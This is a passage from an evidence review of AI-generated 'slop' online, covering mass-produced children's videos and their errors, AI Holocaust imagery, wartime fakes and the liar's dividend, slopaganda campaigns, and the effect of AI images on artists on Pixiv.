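Weedon and colleagues compare slop with junk food, which is cheap and always available, and which many people like. Someone with little time or energy may have good reason to choose either. The comparison is helpful because a product can be both enjoyable and bad for people in large amounts. But researchers have studied the effects of junk food directly and have hardly begun to study those of slop.

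### Attention and wellbeing

Worries about how slop affects attention rest mostly on research into other activities. Weedon and colleagues cite work suggesting that people who rely heavily on AI to write and summarise may reason less well, along with studies of heavy social media use. Neither covers the effects of watching AI videos, and Weedon and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of broader damage is uneven and hard to measure. Li and Banks quote complaints that slop's illogical plots have "ruined" people's attention spans, but nobody tested those people before and after they watched it.

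More is known about short video in general. Li and Banks cite a 2025 *Psychological Bulletin* review by Nguyen and colleagues that pooled research on its "cognitive and mental health correlates". Short video may not cause these correlates, because people who are anxious or find it hard to concentrate may turn to it for relief. The review also looked at short video as a whole rather than AI-generated video in particular.

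Even if short videos harm attention, AI would add to the harm only if it made people watch more of them or if AI clips were worse for viewers than the clips they replaced. Suppose someone still watches for an hour a day but now spends ten minutes of it on AI clips. Little has changed if the harm comes from switching rapidly between clips, but AI could make it worse if the harm comes from incoherent stories or from constantly wondering what is real. Researchers could test whether AI clips are worse by giving two groups the same daily amount of short video for several weeks, with AI clips in only one group's feed, and measuring everyone's concentration and mood before and after.

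## What does it mean for children?

Toddlers can't judge whether a video is any good, and many watch on a device that starts the next clip automatically. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (Woods, McClure and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one 2025 survey, 51% of American parents of very young children said their child watched YouTube every day.

### Why children's video suits mass production

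Video generators can easily imitate nursery songs, which have little or no plot, repeat their words, and can use simple cartoon animals as characters. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes how Monique Hinton, a YouTuber, showed more than a million followers how to make such videos. She asked ChatGPT for "simple, repetitive" lyrics with nonsense words such as "la la", then put them into a video generator, and minutes later she had a reel of dancing children and animals.

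In *Behind the Screen* (2026), a Brookings Institution panel discussion, Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, explained why such clips hold toddlers' attention. Very young children have weak control over their attention, so they look at whatever is flashy and new. The clips Radesky showed were full of sparkles, surprise eggs and exploding ice cream, and oddities such as a pregnant vulture. Makers often add the alphabet or colour names, which lets them call a video educational.

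A channel called Jo Jo Funland posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day, while *Sesame Street* has posted about 3,900 in 20 years. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) describes a road-safety channel that had uploaded over 4,000 videos in about a year. Some channels also publish tutorials on making the same kind of video.

Children's videos earn less per view than other videos because American privacy law stops YouTube from using children's data to personalise advertisements. This may favour AI videos. If a success in the earlier invented example paid $80 instead of $200, a video that cost $40 to film would have to succeed one time in two to break even, which few makers could manage, while a $1 AI clip would have to succeed only one time in 80. YouTube also turns off comments on videos marked "Made for Kids", so adults can't use the comments to warn one another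 about a bad video.

Some makers believe they are doing something useful. Syeda Jaria Hassan, who lives in Sargodha, Pakistan, taught at a Montessori school before she began making AI animal songs full-time. She told the New York Times that children's television has always relied on visual effects and that she is following its example.

### How many children's videos are AI-made?

The best-known figure, that AI made 40% of the videos YouTube recommends to children, comes from a New York Times investigation published in February 2026. Lajka explains the method in *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. Over several weeks, the newspaper's staff used a private browser to play videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon and Ms. Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos and identified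 the AI-made ones using YouTube's labels, visual errors and detection software.

But the figure of "more than 40 per cent" comes from only one of those sessions, which followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus". Lajka doesn't report how many videos that session included, or the share in the other sessions. With 60 videos, the usual margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, and the real margin would be wider because videos in one feed resemble each other. If the journalists chose their most striking session, 40% would also overstate the average. Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), a press release from an American children's advocacy group, omits these limits and applies the 40% to recommendations after "popular preschool shows" in general.

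The session does show that a child can get a lot of AI video without looking for it, since one ordinary nursery song was enough. At home, the feed may also depend on what adults watch. One mother in Texas told the Times that her two-year-old used her account and soon worked out how to scroll through Shorts.

Kapwing's figure for children's videos on TikTok is higher, at 57%, but it comes from hashtag pages rather than a feed. Its staff sorted 2,000 videos listed under children's hashtags and classed 1,147 as slop. Under #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 were slop, compared with about one in ten under #babytok. The gap makes sense if #babytok is mostly parents' films of their own babies, while cartoons are easy to generate. Because rates vary this much between tags, the overall figure depends on which ones Kapwing chose. A sample with three #babytok videos for every #cartoonkids video would have been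 about 32% slop.

Kapwing describes these as videos that TikTok served to children, but they came from hashtag pages, which toddlers don't browse. Nobody seems to have measured the share of AI video in a large sample of real children's feeds.

### Wrong letters and whole grapes

The mistakes in AI-generated children's videos range from the absurd to the dangerous. Sullivan (2026) describes a song about riding in a car, viewed almost 50,000 times, in *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*, an investigation for the education news site The 74 and the magazine Mother Jones. In the video, two cartoon children sit in the front of a moving car without seatbelts, then walk down the middle of a road with cars behind them. The lyrics include "Red means stop, and green means right".

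A video about the 50 American states spells some of them "Ribio Island", "Conmecticut" and "Oklolodia". Another, about vowels, shows consonants, and the letters on screen don't match the ones in the soundtrack. Some errors come halfway through, so a parent who checks only the opening may miss them.

Other videos show a Tyrannosaurus chasing a frightened child, or a crawling baby biting into an apple that seems to be bleeding. Some show babies swallowing whole grapes, which can choke them, or eating honey, which can give them botulism, a potentially fatal illness. In another, a teacher eats raw elderberries, which are toxic.

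Carla Engelbrecht, who has worked for *Sesame Street* and PBS Kids, found many of these examples. She was looking for bad videos and is developing a tool to detect them, so her collection shows that such videos exist but not how common they are.

*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader selection of 605 videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese app RedNote. Each video had a child-related tag and was labelled or tagged as AI. Three specialists in child education checked each one for 26 kinds of risk to preschool children. Distorted bodies were among the most common problems. Dangerous acts that a child might imitate, missing safety cues and illogical events were also fairly frequent, while racial or cultural discrimination was rare. The sample excluded unlabelled AI videos, which may have different faults, and the specialists judged the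 videos without observing any children.

Some of these faults matter more than others. A horse with two extra arms is no stranger than many characters in good cartoons, and "Conmecticut" can't mislead a child who doesn't read yet. A song that gives a letter the wrong sound could confuse a child learning the alphabet. The clips of babies eating honey or whole grapes are the most worrying, because a child who copied one could die. Sullivan does not report any child copying them.

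### What do researchers know about harm?

No published study seems to have tested children before and after they watched AI-made video, though news coverage has sometimes suggested otherwise. In August 2026, Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies in kids* attributed its claim to a study. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’ and violence* points out that the source was a short essay by three researchers at an Italian centre that studies terrorism. They had monitored TikTok videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables commit acts of cruelty, some with imagery from extremist propaganda. They wrote that the clips "may" make violence seem funny or normal, but they tested no children.

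The closest experiments are on television. PsyPost reports on a pooled analysis of studies in which children watched a programme and then took tests of attention and self-control. Fast programmes had no more effect than slow ones, although speed is one of the most common complaints about children's video. But children who had watched programmes with impossible events did moderately worse on the tests than those who had watched realistic ones. The researchers think this effect is short-lived, and individual experiments have had conflicting results.

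AI slop contains many impossible events, so it may have the same effect. But many well-loved cartoons also contain impossible events, and this research gives no reason to think that an AI-generated talking tiger is worse than a hand-drawn one. It also can't show how watching such clips every day for a year affects a child.

There is better reason to doubt that these videos teach much. *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which closer attention to captivating material sometimes went with less learning, probably because the children were distracted or overstimulated. A toddler who stares at an alphabet video may therefore not be learning the alphabet. Woods and colleagues add that two-year-olds have trouble applying what they see on a screen to real life. This weakens the educational claims, but it also makes the youngest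 viewers less likely to absorb the wrong lessons or copy dangerous acts.

Woods and colleagues also looked for a link between toddlers' self-control and what they watched. They gave two-year-olds three tasks, such as waiting for a bell before taking a snack from under a clear cup, and rated videos from the children's YouTube histories. The children's scores were not associated with how many attention-grabbing features the videos had. This is weak evidence that the videos are harmless, because self-control is hard to measure at two and many children couldn't finish the tasks. The histories also date from 2022 to 2024, before most of the AI boom.

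Of 1,032 videos of the kind AI slop is likely to replace, 39% had distracting effects such as flashing images or needless giggling, and only 17% had strong educational content. Just 227 were programmes made for television or another platform. A child loses less when AI clips replace videos like these than when they replace *Sesame Street*.

Woods and colleagues note that children who watch better programmes tend to have stronger language skills, but that their parents may also read to them more. The Digital Wellness Lab says that high screen time may be associated with attention problems, but that many of the studies rely on parents' reports. Parents of restless children may use screens more often to keep them occupied.

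The more dramatic claims about AI slop are expert opinion. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Sullivan that it causes "brain stunt" by wiring young brains incorrectly. Zhang reports that Rachel Franz of Fairplay argues that children who keep seeing balls jump instantly from place to place may start to wonder whether real balls can do that. The Canadian Paediatric Society (2026) advises parents to avoid all AI content marketed for young children because it has "no benefit". In *AI Videos Are Warping Early Learning, Teachers Say* (Stone, 2026), an American school technology coordinator calls the clips colourful but meaningless.

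These experts know a lot about children, and their concerns are plausible, but none has measured the effects they describe. The same few experts also appear repeatedly. Radesky, for example, spoke to the Times, took part in the Brookings panel, helped with Fairplay's campaign and is one of Woods's co-authors. These contributions are not independent findings.

Any harm would probably fall more heavily on poorer children. Woods and colleagues found that toddlers from richer families watched somewhat better videos. Radesky told the panel that exhausted parents without childcare often rely on YouTube to keep their children occupied while they work. Her team has not yet studied whether poorer children see more AI video, but she thinks it highly likely.

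### What campaigners want

On 1 April 2026, Fairplay sent Google and YouTube a letter signed by 135 organisations and 102 experts. They want YouTube to label all AI content, ban it from YouTube Kids and from "Made for Kids" videos on the main site, and stop recommending it to anyone under 18. They also want YouTube to give parents a switch to block it, and Google to stop funding AI videos for children. Google had just announced a $1 million investment in Animaj, an AI animation studio. Zero to Three, an American charity for infants and toddlers, has also argued that platforms should label AI content and stop recommending it or paying for it.

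The signatories admit that "there is much we don't know about the consequences of AI content for children", Levine reports in *Google faces calls to prohibit AI videos for kids on YouTube*. But they think the content is probably mostly harmful, and they criticise YouTube for promoting it without research that shows any benefit. A ban on mass-produced clips seems reasonable even without proof of harm, since a toddler loses very little by missing them. A ban on all AI content is harder to justify because it would also stop useful work. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings panel that AI could help adapt good programmes into dozens of languages or for children with disabilities. Engelbrecht supports labels, but fears they would penalise people like her who use AI carefully.

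### How YouTube and TikTok have responded

YouTube told Levine that it limits AI content on YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels". But the Times had found realistic AI videos there, and YouTube removed the three examples the newspaper sent. It also stopped five channels from earning ad revenue and removed a video of animals being chased and injected with a syringe, though similar videos stayed up on the same channel. After Sullivan's article, YouTube terminated seven more channels. It had evidently missed these cases or acted too slowly on its own.

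Two changes to YouTube's rules affect children's videos. In March 2026, YouTube stopped advertising payments for shocking videos that show young-looking characters in distress with gore or body parts. The rule also covers non-human characters, such as kittens. In May, YouTube made its AI labels more prominent, but only for realistic content. Most AI videos for children seem to be animated, and for animation, viewers have to open the full description to find the notice.

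The new labels don't appear on YouTube Kids, according to CCStartup's repost of a Mashable article, though YouTube has said it is developing some for the app. Even a prominent label won't help a child who can't read unless an adult is watching too.

Parents can set time limits on Shorts and block channels, but a maker can open a new channel faster than a parent can block the old one. Kapwing reports that TikTok lets users reduce the AI content in their feeds and has set up a $2 million fund for education about AI. Neither measure is specific to children. Settings also help only if parents use them, and in a survey that Kapwing cites, only 51% of parents used parental controls on tablets. Franz therefore wants YouTube to block AI videos unless parents choose to allow them.

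YouTube's strictest limits also don't cover most of the toddlers who watch it. Of the 220 regular viewers in Woods and colleagues' sample, 175 used only the main site, and many parents didn't know that YouTube Kids existed.

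## Does it leave people less well informed?

AI slop can leave people less well informed even if they believe none of it. Some viewers may mistake an invented scene for a real one. Others may have to sift through poor videos to find a useful one, such as a good explanation of diabetes, or may stop trusting genuine footage. Some people share pictures they know to be fake because the pictures express their views. Fact-checkers can correct false beliefs, but they can't make useful videos easier to find, and every fake they expose gives people another reason to doubt real footage.

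### Invented scenes from the Holocaust

"The Blanket of Strangers", a Facebook post that was online in August 2025, had an AI-generated picture of a scene that supposedly took place in the Dachau concentration camp. The Dachau memorial reproduced it alongside an open letter that German memorial sites, archives and museums published on 13 January 2026. The letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site, 2026), describes invented pictures of prisoners meeting their liberators and of children crying behind barbed wire.

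The letter's signatories think content farms make many of the AI-generated Holocaust images because the subject gets a strong reaction for little work. The BBC had already found a network of spammers making money this way, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Cause Distress and Distort History on Social Media* (2025). But the signatories say in the letter that other people post such content to dilute the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* reports that Germany's government joined the memorials in demanding that platforms stop the spread.

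Some of the false beliefs that could result are more serious than others. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reports that a Facebook page called "90's History" invented faces for named victims and posted them with facts reworded from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts. A reader could learn true things about a real person but remember a made-up face. Pictures of well-fed prisoners are worse. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, says they are meant to suggest that conditions in the camps weren't so bad.

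Nobody in this debate has measured how many viewers came to believe such things. CBS News' *concern over "AI slop" rewriting history* (2026) reports that Wagner sees the results of trivialising the Holocaust in some young visitors, particularly those from parts of rural eastern Germany where far-right views dominate. But young people there could pick up the same attitudes from family and friends without seeing an AI picture.

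### How viewers receive AI history videos

Early in 2025, many TikTok users began posting AI-generated clips that open with "POV: You wake up" (POV stands for point of view) and show the past through the eyes of someone living in it. In *Examining AI-Generated Historical Narratives and Their Reception*, Brolich and Neovesky (2026) collected data on 5,565 of these videos with English captions from January to September that year. The videos had 765 million views in total. Half had 876 views or fewer, but one had 67.6 million, about 9% of the total.

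Some of these videos may not be slop. Two of the best-known makers say that each video takes them four to eight hours, including research with ChatGPT, and that they want to make viewers curious rather than provide a historical source. But the research is not always thorough. Seventeen captions in the collection invited viewers to wake up as a caveman in 40 BC, when Cleopatra ruled Egypt. Such mistakes matter more if people use social media to learn history. Brolich and Neovesky cite a German survey in which 67.5% of people aged 18 to 39 called digital formats important for information about National Socialism.

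Researchers compared 1,000 comments on videos about the Black Death with 1,000 on videos about the Holocaust. They classed 149 of the Holocaust comments as hateful, offensive or misleading, and 18 of the Black Death comments. Some commenters presented a conspiracy theory about Red Cross statistics as though they were explaining the history, and others joked about Anne Frank. But the Holocaust videos also drew more moral criticism and more comments that added historical context.

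This comparison suggests that the Holocaust attracts more hatred than the plague does, which is probably true of films made by people too. To find out whether AI makes the comments worse, researchers would need to compare them with comments on Holocaust videos made without AI. Another limitation is that a single author classified all 2,000 comments, though the other checked a sample.

More than a third of the comments on each subject mentioned AI or the trend itself, and about half of the videos had the hashtag "#ai", so many viewers probably knew that the scenes were artificial. But a viewer who knows that AI drew a medieval street still can't tell which details are wrong. Brolich and Neovesky couldn't count such errors because TikTok gives researchers the captions and comments but not the videos.

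Stanusch and colleagues found something similar among search results for #history, where photorealistic AI pictures illustrated real events. AI descriptions of the past can also contain errors. Weedon and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT, asked about Neanderthals, presented outdated research as if it were still relevant.

### Finding a good science video

Jones, Newman and colleagues searched YouTube and TikTok in February and March 2025 for videos on ten topics that first-year medical students find difficult, such as the urea cycle (*AI-Generated "Slop" in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, 2025). They judged 57 of the 1,082 relevant videos, or 5.3%, to be slop, which they define as AI material made with little or no apparent care for its accuracy, fluency or usefulness. A video can therefore count as slop even if it is correct.

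Slop made up 13% of the YouTube Shorts (37 of 279) but only 2% of the longer YouTube videos (10 of 535).

Some errors were obvious. One video claimed that biochemistry "allows the sun to rise and set", and another pronounced ETC, short for electron transport chain, as "et cetera". A third compared a channel in a cell membrane to a gate through which worker bees admit their queen, although beehives have no gates and queens seldom leave. Subtler errors are more dangerous for students. One narrator said that adding more enzyme speeds up a reaction only to a limit. That sounds reasonable, but the limit normally appears when someone adds more of the substance the enzyme acts on.

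The true share was probably higher than 5.3%, because one researcher screened the videos for typical signs of AI and could have missed the more convincing ones. It has probably risen since. Hallam's *1 in 5 top TikTok videos in life-impacting industries are now AI-generated*, a marketing agency's study of more than 1,000 videos, covers searches such as "doctor advice" and "saving money". Despite the title, the one in five includes videos made with some help from AI, which may be perfectly good.

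Slop wastes little of students' time if they can recognise it at once. If 5.3% of videos were slop, they would see about one for every 18 other videos. At 35%, Kapwing's figure for science and education hashtags on TikTok, they would see about one for every two others. Students who can't recognise slop can also be misinformed by it, and people looking for an introduction to a subject are the least able to judge whether it is any good.

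Jones and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in popularity between slop and other videos. On YouTube, slop videos averaged roughly a tenth as many views per day as the whole collection, but there were only 47 of them and views varied hugely between videos, so the gap could be due to chance. Thirty-seven of the 47 had no comments.

Health videos were unreliable before AI became common. HealthDay's *Most Doctor-Made YouTube Health Videos Lack Strong Proof, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a review of 309 popular videos about cancer and diabetes made by health professionals. High-quality evidence supported fewer than one in five, and the videos with weaker evidence often attracted more viewers. An AI video that replaces one of these may do little extra damage.

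AI makes it easier to pose as a doctor. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found TikTok accounts on which AI-generated doctors give health advice. Several of the accounts weren't openly selling anything and may have been building an audience to earn from later. Some French-language YouTube channels have used the names of real doctors, so a viewer who looks up the name may be reassured.

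### Real footage dismissed as fake

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, according to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*. A US strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than a hundred girls. AI-generated pictures soon circulated alongside genuine photographs of the victims and their graves, according to Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). Iranian opposition media and accounts run by Iranians abroad then dismissed genuine photographs as AI-generated, giving reasons such as "the lighting is too good". Their claims spread widely before investigators confirmed the photographs were authentic.

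Iran's government had helped the people who denied the bombing. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, told PolitiFact that the regime had illustrated real deaths with fabricated pictures. When fact-checkers identified the fakes, the deniers could cite those findings.

Other wartime fakes misled people. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted an AI-generated satellite picture of an American radar in Qatar, supposedly destroyed by an Iranian drone. The post got almost a million views. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, called the AI videos about the war an "unprecedented flood" in *AI and more shaping Gulf War perceptions in Europe* (2026).

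Fakes make it easier for people confronted with genuine evidence to claim that it is fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to international criminal trials. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice, and the claim could help him even if the judges eventually rejected it. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes haven't fundamentally changed how his team investigates possible war crimes, but they do slow the work down. Investigators who collect evidence for a court must now also show that a picture isn't synthetic.

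People can make such claims without pointing to any particular fake. In 2024, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally had to be AI-generated because the side of her plane didn't reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from the crowd, and thousands of people had been there.

A case from Sudan gives some idea of how many people such doubts can affect. Early in the civil war, supporters of the army claimed that Hmedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all evidence to the contrary was fake. Deepfake detection did not support their claims. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey that included 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Only 52.6% believed it was real. The rest distrusted it or weren't sure, though some may have suspected a twin or an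 impersonator rather than AI. Wishful thinking probably played a part too, since a third of respondents said the news of his death had made them happy.

### How more fakes make real clips harder to trust

Viewers can become less certain about what they see even if they are as good at spotting fakes as ever. Suppose, with invented rates, that they catch 70% of fakes and wrongly suspect 20% of real clips. The chance that a clip they accept as real is in fact fake is:

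fakes they miss ÷ (fakes they miss + real clips they accept)

In a feed of 1,000 clips with 50 fakes, viewers who miss 30% of fakes and accept 80% of real clips would judge 15 fakes and 760 real clips to be real. About 2% of the clips they accept would therefore be fake. If the feed had 500 fakes, they would accept 150 fakes and 400 real clips, and the share would rise to 27%. With the error rates that Xue and colleagues measured in their experiment on everyday scenes, the share would rise from 3% to 38%.

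Being more suspicious has limited benefits. Suppose the same viewers now catch 85% of fakes but wrongly suspect 40% of real clips. In the feed where half the clips are fake, the chance that a clip they accept is fake falls from 27% to 20%. In the feed with 50 fakes, they catch about eight more fakes but reject another 190 real clips. Warnings to distrust everything online could therefore do more harm than good while fakes are still rare.

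Such warnings may also affect how people watch videos. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* suggests that viewers start looking for anomalies once they know a video could be fake, whether or not it is.

### Worry about fakes and trust in news

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey of eight countries, including Brazil, Japan, Britain and the United States, in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Someone with this concern might trust all news less, or might turn to a newspaper because they no longer trust their feed. The second reaction could bring news organisations more readers, but a survey taken once can't show which reaction is more common.

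There is a little evidence on how learning that a video is AI-made affects people's trust in it. *PaperTok* (2026) tested a tool that turns research papers into short AI videos, which viewers generally rated well. Of the general viewers, 36% said that knowing about the AI lowered their trust, while 55% said it made no difference. Two-thirds of the researchers who took part trusted the videos less. The study was small and concerned science, but it suggests that many people judge a video by more than how it was made.

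Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. If so, warnings about AI would cause some of the damage, as would publicising every fake.

### Fakes that people share knowingly

After Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in September 2024, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy spread widely on X. People used it to argue that Joe Biden's government had failed the victims. Users added a note saying it was probably AI-generated, and some who had shared it, including Senator Mike Lee, deleted their posts. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, left her post up and wrote, "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," according to OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024).

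404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the Fuck It Era of AI-Generated Slop* argues that for such people, the picture captured a politically useful feeling. DiResta likewise told OPB that such images were a way to signal support. The note worked on people who had thought the picture was real and were embarrassed to learn otherwise, but it gave Kremer no reason to stop. Nobody knows how many people who shared the picture were like her.

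People who share a picture they know is fake may still strengthen a false belief about the world, both in themselves and in their followers. For example, a picture of a girl who doesn't exist may make them more certain that the government neglected hurricane victims, though it isn't evidence either way.

People can also use "it's only a meme" to excuse a fake that others might well believe. In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, that made her look tearful and her skin darker. The post didn't disclose the change, and officials dismissed it as a meme. According to Weedon and colleagues, DiResta argues that a year of cartoonish AI posts from the administration had made that excuse easier to use.

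### What is slopaganda?

Oxford University Press named "slopaganda" its word of the year for 2026, defining it as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and distribute widely online (*Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, 2026). The word dates from the 1920s, when it meant something poorly made or thoughtless. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) gave it its current sense. The word's relative frequency rose by 1,300% in a year.

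Propagandists who use AI slop copy popular formats and post in bulk, much as commercial slop makers do. During the 2026 war, Iran's supporters made Lego-style cartoons that mocked Donald Trump, and Iranian diplomatic accounts posted a picture of American astronauts on the moon burying files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Trump administration has posted AI images that show detained immigrants as cartoon characters. On Chinese social media, an AI video showed obese Americans struggling on an assembly line.

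Some AI-generated propaganda isn't meant to be mistaken for real footage. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make and fight such material in India and Taiwan. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious because it reduced legal and reputational risks. In Taiwan, people who work against propaganda were more concerned that it distorts how common an opinion seems. If 500 accounts post different cartoons with the same message, a viewer may conclude that many people agree with it, even if every cartoon is plainly artificial.

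Emerson Brooking of DFRLab told the Reuters Institute that people kept watching the Lego videos, some of which last several minutes, because the videos were novel and told a story. Novelty wears off, so their success may be hard to repeat. Dubberley worries that videos like these make war seem like a game, which could lead to more violence and more harm to civilians.

Opponents of repressive governments use similar tools. In Turkey, after the authorities jailed the opposition leader Ekrem İmamoğlu in March 2025, protesters shared AI pictures of riot police arresting the cartoon character Pikachu. In Venezuela, AI presenters read reports by human journalists who would have been in danger if they appeared on screen. A platform that removed all cheaply made political AI content would remove these too.

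### How many people do state campaigns reach?

Most known state campaigns that use AI slop have attracted few real users, according to *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the research company Graphika. The report reviewed nine campaigns, most of them pro-Russian or pro-Chinese. AI let the operators produce more material faster, but the quality remained poor. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left its AI prompts in the articles. Falsos Amigos, which disguised articles from Chinese state television as independent news, left the broadcaster's logo in some pictures.

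One of the nine, Shadow Play, appeared to have a large audience. This group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still count it as a failure because some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake.

However, a lack of comments is weak evidence that few people watched. The typical video in Brolich and Neovesky's collection also had only one comment, yet together those videos had 765 million views. People often watch without commenting, and a narrated essay about Chinese technology gives them less to react to than a kitten video does. Graphika's nine cases include only campaigns that researchers have caught, which may be clumsier than those they haven't. Engagement can also understate visibility. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy themselves note that CopyCop's posts received little engagement, but that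 the French agency responsible for detecting foreign interference considered its visibility very high.

Graphika's next study, *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), found more signs of a real audience. It identified more than 300 accounts and channels on which AI-generated experts, or deepfakes of real ones such as the journalist Rachel Maddow, comment on world affairs. One invented expert appeared on 154 channels. Viewers subscribed and sometimes asked the experts questions, even though YouTube had labelled most of the videos as altered or synthetic. Much of the commentary was factual, but it repeatedly criticised the West and praised China.

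This may not be state propaganda. Sadek and Turner couldn't identify the operators or confirm that they were working together, and some seemed to be motivated by money. A creator who learns that anti-American commentary gets views will produce more of it whether or not a government pays.

The highest claim about reach comes from the 2026 war. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, says that a coordinated pro-Iran campaign got more than 145 million views in the first week, about 72% of them on TikTok. The campaign had over 37,000 pieces of content, so each averaged around 3,900 views. The total doesn't show how many different people watched or how many of the views came from the campaign's own tens of thousands of fake accounts.

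### Does more supply mean more influence?

Sceptics think the cost of making false content was never the main limit on its influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that distribution is the bottleneck, and that AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute. People also have limited attention. Someone who watches 200 clips a day, two of them about politics, may still watch only two political clips when ten times as many are available.

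Even when a message reaches people, it seldom changes their minds. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election made no measurable difference to their knowledge, turnout or opinion of the candidates. Professional campaigns spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, and if they struggle to persuade voters, crude AI-generated cartoons are unlikely to do better.

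The evidence so far mostly suggests that the effect has been limited. Meta concluded after the 2024 elections that AI's effect on its platforms had been "modest and limited in scope", although many people had predicted that AI would disrupt the elections. The nine campaigns Graphika studied fit the same pattern. The median AI history video got 876 views, which shows how little attention most cheaply made content gets.

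The argument about distribution is weaker for feeds than it was for websites. A propagandist who posts 1,000 clips doesn't have to find an audience for any of them, because the recommendation algorithm does that. Brooking considers algorithms essential to the information war over Iran for this reason. Low quality may not limit a clip's reach much either. Indicator's *Good news on the AI slop front* summarises a study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues in which links to lower-quality websites tended to get more engagement on all seven platforms examined. The study covered links, not AI videos, but it is some evidence that users won't just ignore poor material.

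Neither Graphika nor Cyabra measured what viewers believed afterwards, so their work doesn't show whether the people reached were influenced. Researchers could test this by showing AI clips about the war to a randomly chosen group over several weeks, then comparing that group's knowledge and opinions with those of people who hadn't seen the clips.

The sceptics' best evidence also comes from national elections, where most people already have firm loyalties and hear from both sides. A student who looks up the urea cycle has no prior opinion that would make them doubt a wrong explanation, and no opposing side is trying to correct it. The same is true of a teenager whose first picture of Dachau is fake. Slop may therefore mislead people more about unfamiliar subjects than about how to vote.

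## Does it crowd out human-made work?

Slop can harm people who draw, write or film even if nobody prefers it to their work. It competes with them for viewers' time and leads customers to suspect them of using AI too.

### Diluted attention and lost trust

Suppose users of an art website look at a million pictures a day. If artists post 10,000 new pictures, each gets 100 views on average. If other people then add 5,000 AI pictures that are just as popular, and the site attracts no more visitors, the average falls to 67. The artists lose a third of their views, although their work is as good as before. An artist who needs at least 80 views to find posting worthwhile will stop. The loss would be smaller if the AI pictures were less popular than the human ones, and there would be no loss if they raised total views by half, to 1.5 million a day.

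Distrust can drive out honest sellers even when there are plenty of customers. Suppose customers would pay $100 for a hand-drawn portrait and $10 for an AI one, but can't tell them apart before buying. If half the sellers secretly use AI, a portrait is worth $55 on average, so a careful customer won't pay more than that. An artist who needs $70 to cover her time stops selling, which leaves a larger share of AI sellers and lowers the price further. Artists like her start leaving here once more than a third of sellers secretly use AI. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 as a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad used cars. Honest labels or a seller's reputation can prevent it.

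Users don't pay for individual posts in a free feed, but they can still start scrolling past anything that looks AI-generated, including drawings made by people.

### Fewer drawings on Pixiv

The best evidence on attention comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site where people share drawings in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022, the company behind the AI writing service NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. Later that month, Pixiv began requiring users to label AI images.

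Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected 15.2 million artworks posted between January 2022 and January 2024, 16% of them labelled as AI. The weekly peak in new artworks rose from about 130,000 to 200,000 by May 2023, but the number of comments stayed the same. Established creators were as active as before. The number of new creators posting human-made work fell by about 4%, from 69,326 in the first months of 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023.

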